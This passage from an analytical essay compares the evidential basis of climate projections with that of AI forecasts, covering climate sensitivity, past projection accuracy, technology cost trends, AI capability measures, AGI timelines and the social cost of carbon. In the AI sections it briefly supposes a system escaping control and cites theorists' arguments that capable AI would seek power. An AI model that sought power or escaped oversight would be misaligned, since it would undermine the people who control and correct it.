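where $C_0$ is the original concentration, $C$ is the new one and $F_{2\times}$ is the forcing from a doubling. Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues (2021), in *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks and Climate Sensitivity*, put $F_{2\times}$ at 3.93 watts, give or take 0.47. Their work is a chapter of the latest full assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research. The concentration was about 278 parts per million in 1750 and 410 in 2019, so the formula gives a forcing of 2.2 watts, close to the 2.16 in the chapter. Because of the logarithm, going from 280 to 560 parts per million has the same effect as going from 560 to 1,120. The gas already blocks most of the heat at the wavelengths it absorbs best, so further gas acts mainly at the edges of that band.

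A warmer Earth radiates more heat, which eventually restores the balance. If nothing else changed, each degree of warming would send out about 3.2 extra watts per square metre, and a doubling of carbon dioxide would warm the planet by 3.93 / 3.2, or about 1.2°C. But warming changes other things, which scientists call feedbacks. Warmer air holds more water vapour, itself a greenhouse gas. Together with a related change in how temperature falls with height, this cancels about 1.3 of the 3.2 watts. Melting snow and ice reflect less sunlight, and changes in clouds trap more heat on balance. The net figure is 1.16 watts per degree, so the warming from a doubling is

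$$\Delta T = \frac{3.93}{1.16} \approx 3.4°\text{C}$$

This figure comes from the physics of each process. Forster and colleagues combined it with evidence from thermometer records and ancient climates, and reached a best estimate of 3°C for climate sensitivity. They consider a range of 2.5 to 4°C likely and 2 to 5°C very likely. They are virtually certain that sensitivity exceeds 1.5°C, but cannot rule out a value above 5°C.

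The oceans take centuries to warm fully, so forecasts for this century depend more on the transient climate response. This is the warming when carbon dioxide has doubled after rising by 1% a year for about 70 years. The best estimate is 1.8°C, with a very likely range of 1.2 to 2.4°C.

The most convenient figure for policy is the warming per tonne emitted. The IPCC's 2021 summary for policymakers puts it at 0.45°C for every 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63°C. The relationship is nearly linear, so the next 1,000 billion tonnes should cause about as much warming as the last. At roughly 40 billion tonnes a year, the world is adding about 0.02°C annually. Closing a coal plant would avoid about 0.00007°C if it prevented 150 million tonnes of emissions.

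Warming rises roughly in proportion to cumulative carbon dioxide emissions because two effects nearly cancel. Each extra tonne in the air adds less forcing than the one before, since forcing rises with the logarithm of concentration, but the oceans also absorb carbon and heat less effectively as emissions accumulate. This relationship is central to climate policy, but it is a regularity that holds under certain conditions, not a law of physics. It deserves more trust than the doubling of transistor counts because scientists understand those conditions and can say what would disrupt them.

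### Where climate models need more than laws

A global climate model divides the atmosphere into boxes, typically about 100 kilometres across. Most clouds are much smaller than a box, so the model cannot calculate them from the laws of motion and heat. Modellers use approximate formulas that relate average cloud cover to conditions in the whole box, and tune some of the numbers in them until the results resemble the real climate. The formulas have some physical basis, but numbers tuned to today's climate may not suit a warmer one.

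As the IPCC explains, clouds are the most uncertain feedback because they both reflect sunlight and trap heat, and warming changes both effects. Forster and colleagues estimate that changes in clouds cancel 0.42 watts per degree, with a very likely range of −0.10 to 0.94. Changing only the cloud feedback in the calculation above to the ends of that range gives a climate sensitivity of 2.3°C or 6.1°C. The upper end is further from the middle because the feedbacks are in the denominator. The 2 to 5°C range has a lower upper end only because scientists also have evidence from past climates.

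More research has helped, though not steadily. Satellite data and detailed simulations roughly halved the uncertainty about clouds between the IPCC's 2013 and 2021 assessments. Yet estimates of climate sensitivity vary more across the newest generation of models than across the previous one. Some of the new models project too much warming because modellers changed them to make their clouds match satellite observations more closely.

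Aerosols, the fine particles from burning fuel and other sources, cool the planet, but nobody knows exactly how much. Forster and colleagues put greenhouse-gas forcing since 1750 at 3.84 watts per square metre and aerosol forcing at −1.1, with a range of −1.7 to −0.4. The net forcing from the two is about 3.4 watts if the cooling is weak and about 2.1 if it is strong. The observed warming is the same either way, so if the cooling is strong, each watt must have caused about 1.6 times as much warming as it would have if the cooling is weak. We can't tell from the temperature record alone which is right.

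Researchers still disagree about climate sensitivity. *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivity and recent record-breaking warm years* (Boardman, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) cites recent estimates as low as 2.2°C and as high as 4.5°C. Physical laws imply that more carbon dioxide will warm the planet by more than a negligible amount, but researchers have not yet been able to use them to determine whether the effect is closer to two degrees or to four.

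### Weather, climate and society

Climate projections are possible even though growing errors limit weather forecasts to about two weeks. In 1975, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz distinguished predicting a system's path from its present state, as weather forecasters do, from predicting how its statistics respond to outside conditions, as climate projections do. Similarly, anyone can predict that a pan of boiling water will boil faster if the gas is turned up, even though the position of the next bubble is unpredictable.

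Climate scientists predict averages over decades from outside conditions, namely sunlight, greenhouse gases and aerosols, so errors in measuring today's weather hardly matter. The method works only if the system's starting point has little lasting effect and the relation between the outside conditions and the averages is known.

Parts of society work like this. A life insurer does not know which customers will die next year, but can use their ages to predict how many will. This works because most deaths are nearly independent of each other, and it fails in a pandemic. A single war or invention can permanently shift the averages of a whole society, so the effects of its starting conditions are much less likely to fade.

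For AI, the computing power used in training might play the role of carbon dioxide. Language models have improved fairly smoothly at predicting text as developers have trained them with more computing power, even though nobody could say in advance which design would work best. But nobody has derived this relation from anything more basic, whereas physicists can use laboratory measurements to calculate how much heat carbon dioxide absorbs. Computing power is also not really an outside condition, since companies buy more of it when their last system did well. However, emissions are not entirely an outside condition either, and AI forecasters could assume a path of computing power in advance, as climate scientists do with emissions.

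A harder problem is that an AI catastrophe would be a single event. Predicting how the average ability of AI systems changes with computing power is a statistical forecast. Predicting whether a particular system will escape control in a particular year is more like predicting a storm, and estimating its probability would require many comparable cases or an understanding of the causes.

### How past climate projections fared

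*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections, the oldest from 1970, with observed warming up to 2017. A projection counted as consistent with observations if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two included zero. Ten of the 17 met this criterion. Four had projected too much warming and three too little.

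A projection can fail because the physics is wrong or because the modeller assumed the wrong emissions. To separate the two, Hausfather and colleagues calculated how much warming each model produced for a given forcing,

$$TCR_{\text{implied}} = F_{2\times} \frac{\Delta T}{\Delta F}$$

and compared it with the same ratio in the observations. On this test, 14 of the 17 passed. A well-known set of projections from 1988, by the NASA scientist James Hansen and colleagues, shows the difference. The temperatures were too high in their high and middle scenarios, but the warming for a given forcing was consistent with observations in both.

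The score of 14 out of 17 measures how well the models captured the physics, but it requires knowledge of the forcing that nobody had at the time. The score of 10 out of 17 is closer to what a government would have experienced if it had planned around the projected temperatures. Even that score makes some of the early models look better than they were. Several from the 1970s contained two errors that offset each other. They assumed that the planet responds to forcing at once, which made their projections too warm, and they left out every influence except carbon dioxide, which made their projections too cool.

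The projections also share much of their physics, so they are not 17 independent tests. None covers more than 47 years. Still, modellers made them before the warming happened, so they could not have tuned them to it.

Boardman and colleagues have since checked the newest models against data up to 2024, the first year more than 1.5°C warmer than before the industrial age. They compared warming since about 1980 with the transient climate response across 31 models, then used the observed warming to estimate the real response. Their estimate is 1.81°C, with a very likely range of 1.28 to 2.33°C, which is almost exactly the IPCC's figure. For the rest of the century, they estimate warming in the low to middle part of the models' range, so the models that project the most warming are probably wrong.

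### Masrani's doubts about climate projections

In an appendix to the same essay, Masrani is much less confident about climate science. He follows Nate Silver, the statistician who wrote *The Signal and the Noise*, and argues that climate predictions 80 to 100 years ahead are basically meaningless because forecasters lack the information to make them. Silver found only two conclusions that the IPCC's scientists called absolutely certain: the greenhouse effect exists, and more greenhouse gas will warm the planet. He also cited a 2008 survey in which 94% of climate scientists agreed that the climate was changing, but only 19% thought models did a good job of predicting sea levels 50 years ahead.

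This undermines Masrani's contrast. Daniel had compared AI forecasts with projections of the climate in 2100. If those projections are meaningless, Masrani cannot use them to show that physical laws give climate forecasts a support that AI forecasts lack. The only climate claim left is that more greenhouse gas means more warming, which is not enough to set a carbon tax or decide how high to build a sea wall.

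Masrani could fall back on saying that climate policy needs only the modest claim. If we know that emissions cause warming and that warming has already done harm, we have a reason to cut emissions even without a forecast for 2100. But someone worried about AI can argue similarly from the failures of present systems and the lack of any known limit to their abilities.

He also concedes too much to Silver. The climate is complicated, but forecasting average global temperature does not require forecasting every part of it, and the track record of projections that Hausfather and colleagues compiled is good over several decades. Physical laws support a projection for 2100 more strongly than the appendix implies, though less strongly than the comparison with Halley's Comet suggests.

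### Measuring how reliable a trend is

Masrani is right that a trend can stop at any time, but how often trends stop is a question that researchers can study. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected yearly costs for 66 technologies, from transistors to beer, and kept the 53 that had clearly become cheaper. They assumed that the logarithm of the cost, $y$, changes every year by a constant amount plus a random shock:

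$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t$$

Here $\mu$ is the trend, negative for a technology that is getting cheaper, and $n_t$ is the shock, whose typical size is $K$. Shocks are permanent, so next year's cost starts from wherever this year's ended up. Someone who estimates the trend from $m$ yearly changes and forecasts $\tau$ years ahead should expect an average squared error, in units of $K^2$, of

$$\Xi(\tau) = \frac{m-1}{m-3}\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

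The term $\tau$ comes from future shocks. The term $\tau^2/m$ comes from error in the estimated trend. It grows faster, and is the larger of the two once the forecast horizon is longer than the record.

To test this, Farmer and Lafond made forecasts from many past dates, using the previous six years of data for each technology, and checked the results up to 20 years later. Over 6,391 forecasts, the errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts. They were larger than predicted because good and bad years tend to come in runs, but applying the same correction for this to every technology made the predicted and measured errors agree. The data included several trends that broke, so the measured errors already reflect some breaks.

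Their solar forecast shows what this means in practice. The price of solar modules had fallen by about 10% a year over 33 years, with $K = 0.15$, and stood at $0.82 per watt in 2013. Applying the corrected formula gives these prices, in 2013 dollars:

| Year | Median forecast | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $0.30 | $0.07 to $1.29 |
| 2030 | $0.15 | $0.02 to $1.18 |
| 2100 | $0.00014 | $0.0000001 to $0.20 |

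A trend can be a respectable guide for 20 years but almost useless for predicting a century ahead. Farmer and Lafond published a forecast only up to 2030, and for that year they gave a 5% chance that modules would cost more than in 2013. The row for 2100 applies their method far beyond anything they tested, and the top of its range is about two million times the bottom. It also ignores the cost of glass and metal, which would stop prices falling long before modules cost a hundredth of a cent per watt.

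The choice of technologies also matters. Farmer and Lafond left out 13 that showed no clear improvement, including nuclear power, which had become more expensive. That is reasonable in a study of technologies that improve, but a forecaster with only a few years of data may not know whether a new technology will be one of them.

### The record of solar forecasts

Expecting a trend to stop can also be a mistake. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) examined 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projections came from nine teams whose models combine the economy, energy and climate, the sort of model that informs the IPCC. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year, and none reached 6%. The actual fall was 15% a year. At these rates, a system that cost $100 at the start would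 have cost $77 after ten years on the average projection and about $54 on the fastest projections, but the actual cost was about $20.

Many such models assumed a minimum price for solar power, and actual prices repeatedly fell below it. A 2010 forecast that extended the historical relation between cost and total production did far better. Even the technology writer Ramez Naam, a notable optimist, was too cautious. His *Solar's Future is Insanely Cheap* (2020) reports that solar power in 2020 cost less than half what he had forecast in 2011, and less than a quarter of what the International Energy Agency had forecast in 2010. The errors have continued in the same direction, according to *The future arrived early* (2025) in pv magazine, a trade publication with an obvious interest in the subject.

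Solar power is a favourable case, but experts did worse than simple extrapolation for other technologies too. *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs*, from the European Commission's research news service CORDIS, describes a comparison of cost forecasts for six energy technologies with their actual costs in 2019. Methods based on past data were more accurate than structured surveys of experts. The comparison covered at most ten years.

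Way and colleagues note that the cost of such technologies is predictable even when the innovations that reduce it are not. Forecasters could predict the cost without making the discoveries, as with the drug company's compounds. Climate policy depends on such trends as well as on physical laws, because the price of solar panels affects both the cost of cutting emissions and how much people emit if nobody makes them stop.

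### Trends in AI capability

Few measurements of general progress in AI existed when Masrani wrote, but there are now several. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person, and estimates the length at which a system has a 50% chance of success. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put this length at 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent systems by up to 20%. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR reported at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

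The horizon has grown exponentially, but the measured rate depends on the starting date. In the January figures, it doubled about every 196 days since 2019 and every 89 days since 2024. Growing from 16 hours to 2,000 hours, a working year, takes about seven doublings. AI systems would get there around the end of 2027 at the faster rate and around the end of 2029 at the slower one. If the trend holds, this two-year difference matters less for planning than one might expect.

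It is much harder to say whether the trend will hold, partly because the data cover only seven years. If AI progress behaved like the technologies that Farmer and Lafond studied, which nobody has shown, misjudging the trend would contribute more to forecast error than new shocks beyond seven years, and over ten times as much by 2100. METR also considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours because it has too few long tasks, and the trend has now passed that point. Most of the tasks are in software and have results that a computer can check, and a system that completes a task half the time may be of little use for work in which mistakes have serious consequences.

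Epoch AI, a research institute, combines scores on many tests into a single Capabilities Index. The best score was 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and, according to its *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), 167 for OpenAI's latest flagship. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the best score had grown by about 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90% faster than before. At those rates, a forecast that extended the old trend from April 2024 would now be about 17 points too low, equal to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. Because this trend broke by speeding up, Masrani's warning is no more a reason to expect slow progress than fast progress.

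The index has no natural unit. A degree of warming is the same increase in temperature whether it starts from 14°C or 15°C, but a ten-point rise in the index may correspond to a large or very small change in what AI systems do in the world. A climate scientist who calculates the warming from a tonne of carbon dioxide knows what the result measures, whereas an AI forecaster who extends the index still has to work out what the projected score means.

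### Forecasts of general AI

In 2021, Masrani called it completely nonsensical to predict AGI within 50 years. He was objecting to dates such as 2040 to 2050, which he attributed to Bostrom. Most current forecasts give similar or earlier dates. In July 2026, the forecasts on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, were August 2028 for a "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first general AI system. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) surveyed experts and people with a record of accurate forecasting. It defined AGI more demandingly, as a system better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median respondent gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree by 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that this happens, the median date was 2050 for the experts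 and 2047 for the others.

The experts' combined figures imply a roughly 40% chance by 2050, and a higher one by 2071. Part of the gap between 2028 and 2050 comes from differing definitions, since a system could pass a set of tests long before it outperformed nearly every lawyer and accountant. Because of these differences, people now disagree about whether AGI has already arrived. In September 2026, the Spanish newspaper Expansión reported the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's view that GPT-6 Astra does not qualify.

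A prediction may be badly defined, but it is not nonsense if some people think it has already come true. Masrani could answer that his objection was that no sound method existed in 2021, and that a lucky guess does not prove him wrong. That is reasonable, and agreement among many forecasters today does not prove that a sound method exists either. But this defence makes his objection one about the quality of the evidence, which has improved since he wrote.

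### From capability to catastrophe

Even if the capability trends continue and AGI arrives in 2032, a catastrophe would still require a system that is able to do enormous harm, that acts harmfully because of its own aims or those of the people using it, and that no one manages to stop. METR's task lengths and Epoch AI's index measure none of these conditions, so someone who puts the risk at 0.1% and someone who puts it at 10% can agree about every point on both graphs.

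Greater AI capability may raise or lower the risk. A system that is better at finding weaknesses in software can help an attacker break in or help a defender repair them first. Adding carbon dioxide, by contrast, never cools the surface on average, and scientists can calculate a lower limit for the warming.

The climate case also has a gap between the measured quantity, temperature, and the harm. The effect of 3°C of warming on harvests and incomes depends on people as well as physics. But some of the harm follows from further physical laws, because warming expands seawater and melts ice, which raises the sea level. Theorists have argued that capable AI systems would tend to seek power whatever their goals, and this tendency might similarly connect AI capability to harm. Their arguments depend on assumptions about how such systems choose what to do, and nobody has tested those assumptions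 on a system as capable as the ones they worry about.

Masrani's contrast is therefore sound for the step from greenhouse gases to warming. Physical laws fix the direction of that effect and keep its size within about a factor of two or three, while AI forecasters have nothing comparable for the step from capability to catastrophe. But the forecasts that precede these steps, of emissions and of AI progress, both extend trends in technology, and the AI trends may be no less reliable for the next few years.

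The distinction between laws and trends does not rule out finding the missing support. If researchers understood why training produces the aims and abilities it does, they might be able to say under what conditions a system would be dangerous, just as climate scientists can now say what would make the relationship between emissions and warming depart from a straight line.

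## The contested assumptions in climate projections

To decide how much to spend on avoiding a tonne of carbon dioxide emissions, a government needs to estimate the damage that tonne would cause as well as the warming. *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* (Rennert, Errickson and colleagues, 2022) describes how economists usually estimate this damage. They project population and income, use these to project emissions, and then use a climate model to calculate the warming. They put a money value on the resulting damage in each future year and convert the total into a single sum today. The climate model is based on physical laws, but the rest of the calculation depends on what people will do and what they value.

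### How modellers build emissions scenarios

An emissions scenario is an assumed path of future emissions. To build one, modellers start with a storyline about the century, covering population, economic growth, technology and how well countries cooperate. They enter these assumptions into an integrated assessment model, which links the economy to energy use, emissions and the climate, and calculate how much fuel people would burn and how they would use land. Climate scientists then feed the resulting emissions into more detailed climate models.

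Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, set out seven new scenarios for the current round of climate models, known as CMIP7. Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, ran them through a simple climate model to estimate the warming. Four of them cover the whole range of central estimates for 2100:

| Scenario | Assumption | Net CO2, 2024–2100 (billion tonnes) | Warming in 2100 (5–95% range) |
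|---|---|---|---|
| High | Governments undo existing climate policies | 3,820 | 3.3°C (2.6–4.4) |
| Medium | Policies stay as they were in 2025 | 2,814 | 2.9°C (2.2–3.9) |
| Low | Governments aim to stay below 2°C | 673 | 1.8°C (1.3–2.7) |
| Very low | Governments aim for 1.5°C with as little excess as plausible | 310 | 1.6°C (1.1–2.5) |

The ranges reflect uncertainty about how the climate responds to a given emissions path. The range for the Medium scenario is 1.7°C wide, the same as the gap between the central estimates for High and Very low. On these figures, the temperature in 2100 depends about as much on which emissions path people take as on how the climate responds.

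Van Vuuren and colleagues deliberately give no probabilities for their scenarios. Other researchers have tried to, but they object that this takes methodological choices and subjective judgements that few in the field share. Van Vuuren and colleagues require only that each scenario be plausible, meaning that its likelihood is not negligible, and they admit that plausibility is also a subjective judgement. In every scenario, they assume that climate change does no harm to the economy that produces the emissions. This matters most in the High scenario, where the harm would be greatest.

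Scenarios are therefore conditional predictions of the kind Popper allowed. But an engineer deciding how high to build a sea wall still has to judge how likely the High scenario is. When modellers leave out the probabilities, they leave that judgement to the engineer, who probably knows less about energy policy than they do.

### The dispute over the highest scenario

Modellers published the RCP8.5 scenario in 2011 and later a close successor, SSP5-8.5. Both assumed a century of growing coal use. In SSP5-8.5, the world emits about 126 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2100, roughly three times as much as now. Hausfather calculates between 4.6 and 4.9°C of warming for the two scenarios.

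Hausfather says that high-emissions scenarios such as RCP8.5 always represented a worst case, but researchers often used RCP8.5 as the baseline, the future to expect if governments did nothing. Critics objected that the world was unlikely to burn as much coal as the scenario assumed. *Probabilistic Projections of Baseline 21st Century CO2 Emissions* (2019) assigned probabilities to emissions paths and concluded that two less extreme scenarios made better baselines. The IPCC's 2021 assessment, as quoted in *Impacts and risks of "realistic" global warming projections for the 21st century* (2024), acknowledged that the likelihood of RCP8.5 and SSP5-8.5 was low.

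Van Vuuren and colleagues now call emissions that high implausible, because renewable energy has become cheap, governments have adopted climate policies and recent emissions have grown more slowly. Their High scenario has half the cumulative emissions of SSP5-8.5 and about a quarter less than SSP3-7.0, one of the two baselines preferred in the 2019 study.

Climate policy accounts for only part of the difference of about 1.7°C between the old worst case and today's outlook. Skeptical Science's *On the death of RCP8.5* compares today's outlook with the average of many baseline scenarios, about 3.5°C, and estimates that progress in policy and technology has reduced expected warming by about 0.7°C. The old worst case was about 1°C above that average, and this extra warming was never likely to happen.

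Extreme scenarios are still worth studying, although it was a mistake to treat an emissions path with no assigned probability as a forecast. Planners need to know what a very hot world would be like, and lower emissions could still produce one if the climate proved more sensitive than expected. The range for the new High scenario extends to 4.4°C.

### Warming under current policies

Climate Action Tracker, an independent project, and the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) regularly estimate how much warming current policies would lead to by 2100. NewClimate Institute, a partner in the Tracker, gives the Tracker's estimates from 2015 and 2025, and LBC's *World faces 'irrecoverable overshoot' on warming without rapid action* reports its latest. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) gives UNEP's estimate from that year and the previous one, and Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world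 will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) reports its latest.

| Year of estimate | Climate Action Tracker | UNEP |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 3.6°C | – |
| 2024 | 2.7°C | 3.1°C |
| 2025 | 2.6°C | 2.8°C |
| 2026 | 2.7°C | 2.8°C |

Climate Action Tracker's estimate fell by about 1°C in ten years, with almost all of the drop before 2021. The 2015 estimate of 3.6°C assumed that the policies of that year would continue, and governments then changed them, so the drop does not mean the forecast failed. But anyone who had planned for 3.6°C would have had to revise the plan because of changes in politics and technology. Estimates of how the climate responds to emissions changed much less.

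Some of the small recent changes in projected warming come from revised methods and data. The Tracker's estimate fell in 2025 largely because of a new way of extending China's emissions to 2100, and UNEP attributes 0.1°C of its own drop that year to changes in method. UNEP's estimate of warming if countries keep their pledges rose from 2.3–2.5°C in 2025 to 2.6°C in 2026. NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026) reports that one of UNEP's authors gave two reasons for the rise, that the United States left the Paris Agreement and that researchers revised past emissions upwards.

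### Prior probabilities and extreme warming

Daniel's fourth premise was that the probability of extreme warming depends heavily on the prior for climate sensitivity. Suppose two researchers know only that climate sensitivity lies between 1 and 10°C, and both try to start without favouring any answer. One treats every value in that range as equally likely, so values above 5°C get a probability of 5/9, or 56%. The other considers the extra heat that the Earth radiates for each degree of warming, which equals 3.93 watts per square metre divided by the sensitivity, and treats every value of that as equally likely. Sensitivities above 5°C then get a probability of only 1/9, or 11%.

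They then see the same evidence and update by Bayes' rule,

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

where the likelihood ratio compares how probable the evidence is if sensitivity is above 5°C with how probable it is otherwise. Suppose that ratio is 1 to 20. The first researcher's odds fall from 5:4 to 1:16, a probability of about 6%. The second's fall from 1:8 to 1:160, or about 0.6%.

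With much stronger evidence, say 1 to 1,000, the probabilities would fall to about 0.12% and 0.012%. Both are small, but the first is still ten times the second. More data therefore settles the question for someone who cares about the most likely amount of warming, but not for someone who thinks warming above 5°C would be so terrible that even a 0.1% chance should dominate policy, as the economist Martin Weitzman's argument about extreme outcomes can suggest. Daniel was right that the prior matters for the tail of the distribution, but it matters much less for the IPCC's best estimate of 3°C, which several kinds of evidence support.

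### How economists estimate damage

A damage function gives the loss that a certain amount of warming causes, usually as a percentage of the world's income. A common form is

$$D(T) = aT^2$$

where $T$ is the warming and $a$ is a number that the economist estimates. Tol (2025), in *Trends and biases in the social cost of carbon*, collected the assumptions behind several decades of studies. Before 2012, they assumed on average that 2.5°C of warming would make people worse off by the equivalent of 1.1% of their income. After 2012, the average was 2.1%.

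The shape of the damage function matters more as warming increases. If the loss is 2.1% at 2.5°C, then at 5°C it is 4.2% if losses grow linearly with warming, 8.4% if they grow with its square and 16.8% if they grow with its cube. Nobody has observed a modern economy in a world 5°C warmer, and the three curves differ little over the warming so far. Economists who estimate losses at 5°C are therefore extending a curve beyond the data, as technology forecasters do.

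Researchers estimate the damage curve in several ways. Rennert and colleagues added up damage in four sectors. Of the $185 of harm they attribute to each tonne of carbon dioxide, $90 comes from deaths due to temperature, $84 from agriculture, about $9 from energy use and $2 from rising seas. The agriculture estimate ranges from a benefit of $23 to a loss of $263, because carbon dioxide also helps some plants grow. This method shows where the harm comes from, but any harm outside the four sectors counts as zero.

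Other economists compare how fast economies grew in hotter and cooler years and apply the difference to future warming. Their results depend on whether heat reduces output once or slows growth permanently. An economy that loses 1% of its output in a hot year and then recovers has lost little. If warming cuts annual growth from 2% to 1.8%, the economy is about 14% smaller after 75 years than it would have been. A temporary loss and a lasting one are hard to tell apart in a few decades of data because a slow recovery looks much like a permanent loss. Tol finds that estimates of the harm per tonne of carbon dioxide are about $72 higher on average in studies that assume an effect on growth.

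A third method combines published estimates into one curve. *The social costs of aviation CO2 and contrail cirrus* compares such a curve, by Howard and Sterner, with one by the economist William Nordhaus. With everything else equal, the estimated harm from a tonne of carbon dioxide is slightly more than three times as high with Howard and Sterner's curve. The choice mattered less for Rennert and colleagues, whose result changed by only −18% and +11% when they replaced their four sectors with each of two global curves in turn.

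### A retracted estimate

In April 2024, *Nature* published a study by Kotz, Levermann and Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research. They projected that climate change would reduce income by 19% within 26 years and cost $38 trillion a year by 2049. They used historical data on temperature, rainfall and growth for regions within countries, where earlier work had used national data (Potsdam Institute, *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages*, 2025). They retracted the paper on 3 December 2025 (Retraction Watch, 2025; Potsdam Institute, *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change*, 2025).

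Two published critiques led to the retraction. One found anomalies in the data for Uzbekistan. The study had projected that world output would be 62% lower by 2100, about three times the loss in similar studies. Without Uzbekistan, the projected loss was close to what those studies found.

Christof Schötz, who works partly at the Potsdam Institute himself, wrote the other critique, *Matters Arising* (2025). He argued that the study treated regions as more independent than they are. Regions that trade with each other often boom and slump together, so 1,600 of them might contain no more information than 100 independent ones. The true margin of error would then be four times the calculated one. Schötz concluded that the results were no longer statistically significant after a proper correction.

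The authors corrected the data and revised their method. Their new estimate is a 17% loss after 26 years, with a wider range. It had not passed peer review when they retracted the paper. Schötz told Retraction Watch that the new version still does not account for strong correlations between distant regions in the same economic zone. The authors replied that the correlations weaken with distance.

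If Schötz is right, these data cannot distinguish the estimated loss from zero, which does not mean that warming is harmless. The problem with Uzbekistan is more worrying for long-range projections, because data from one country with less than 1% of the world's people roughly tripled a forecast for 2100. A network of central banks had just used the study to update its own damage estimates, according to EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn’t broken*.

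### The social cost of carbon

The social cost of carbon is the value today of all the present and future harm caused by emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. By 2022, the US government had used it to assess more than 60 major regulations, including standards for vehicles and power plants. Published estimates vary enormously.

| Estimate | Dollars per tonne of CO2 |
|---|---|
| US government's usual figure in 2022 | 51 |
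| Tol's weighted average of published estimates | 56 |
| 2023 version of Nordhaus's DICE model, baseline | 66 |
| Rennert and colleagues | 185 (5–95% range 44 to 413) |
| *The social costs of aviation CO2 and contrail cirrus*, all cases | 26 to 1,800 |

The DICE figure comes from *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon*. The estimates use dollars of different years, but this explains little of the variation. Tol's average is $207 per tonne of carbon, which is $56 per tonne of carbon dioxide, since a tonne of carbon makes 3.67 tonnes of the gas. (Tol's abstract multiplies by 3.67 instead of dividing, so its figures per tonne of carbon dioxide are far too high.)

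Only 1.6% of the estimates in Tol's collection imply that emitting carbon dioxide does more good than harm. This doesn't mean the probability of net harm is 98.4%, because the ten most prolific authors account for almost half of the literature and most papers adjust an existing model. Still, economists rarely disagree about whether emissions do net harm, even when their estimates of its size differ by a factor of ten.

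Much of the variation comes from discounting. At an annual discount rate $r$, damage of $D$ dollars in $t$ years counts today as

$$\frac{D}{(1+r)^t}$$

so $1,000 of damage a century from now counts as $52 at 3%, $138 at 2% and $226 at 1.5%. Economists often calculate the rate as

$$r = \rho + \eta g$$

Here $\rho$ is the discount applied to people's welfare only because they live later, $g$ is the growth of consumption per person, and $\eta$ describes how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. *Simple Rules for Climate Policy and Integrated Assessment* uses 1.5% for $\rho$, 1.45 for $\eta$ and 2% for $g$, which gives a discount rate of 4.4%. It lists $\rho$ and $\eta$ as ethical assumptions, which leaves $g$ as the only prediction.

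Rennert and colleagues estimate the social cost of a tonne of carbon dioxide at $80 with a discount rate of 3%, $118 at 2.5%, $185 at 2% and $308 at 1.5%. Two people could therefore accept the same forecasts of emissions, warming and damage and still disagree nearly fourfold about the cost of emitting a tonne. When Rennert and colleagues replaced the assumptions of an earlier version of the DICE model one by one, the estimate rose from $44 to $185, and the lower discount rate accounted for 74% of the increase. That share depends partly on the order of the changes, because the discount rate was changed last, after the other changes had already raised the estimate. Lowering the discount rate multiplied the estimate by 2.3, and the other changes multiplied it by 1.8.

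Rennert and colleagues defend a 2% discount rate with recent interest rates and a survey of economists. Interest rates show how people trade their own present consumption for later consumption. Applying them to people not yet born requires a further ethical judgment, and longtermists, who think future people matter as much as we do, would set the pure rate of time preference, $\rho$, at zero. Tol finds that the average $\rho$ fell from 2.3% before 2000 to 1.5% afterwards, and that changes in the discount rate explain the upward trend in published estimates of the social cost of carbon. Some of the apparent increase in the harm from a tonne of carbon dioxide therefore reflects a change in economists' values.

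### Projections to 2300

Carbon dioxide stays in the air for so long that economists must calculate its effects beyond 2100. Rennert and colleagues use projections of population, income and emissions that run to 2300. The projections combine statistical models with the judgement of experts, who allowed for future changes in policy and technology. Unlike the CMIP7 scenarios, they have probabilities.

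Median projected emissions fall to 17 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2100, about 40% of today's level, with a 5–95% range from −7 to 62 billion. A negative figure means people remove more carbon dioxide than they emit. The SSP5-8.5 scenario, at 126 billion tonnes, is about twice the top of that range. Projected world population peaks at 11 billion around 2130 and falls to 7.3 billion in 2300, with a range of 2.8 to 21 billion.

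Projected economic growth ranges from 0.17% to 2.7% a year, with a median of 0.88%. Compounded over 280 years, this seemingly narrow range means that people in 2300 could be anywhere from 1.6 to about 1,700 times as rich as people are now. A range that wide is of very little use for predicting how they will live or how badly a hotter climate will affect them.

Damage estimates have to be extended too. *Advancing the estimation of future climate impacts within the United States* describes a model built to estimate damage up to 2090. To reach 2300, its developers extended the damage functions in straight lines, including to temperatures more than 10°C above the starting point. Xiong and Tanaka (2025), in *Extending Integrated Assessment Model scenarios until 2150 using an emulation Framework*, object to similarly simple assumptions about emissions, which modellers typically hold constant after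 2100 or reduce to zero in a straight line.

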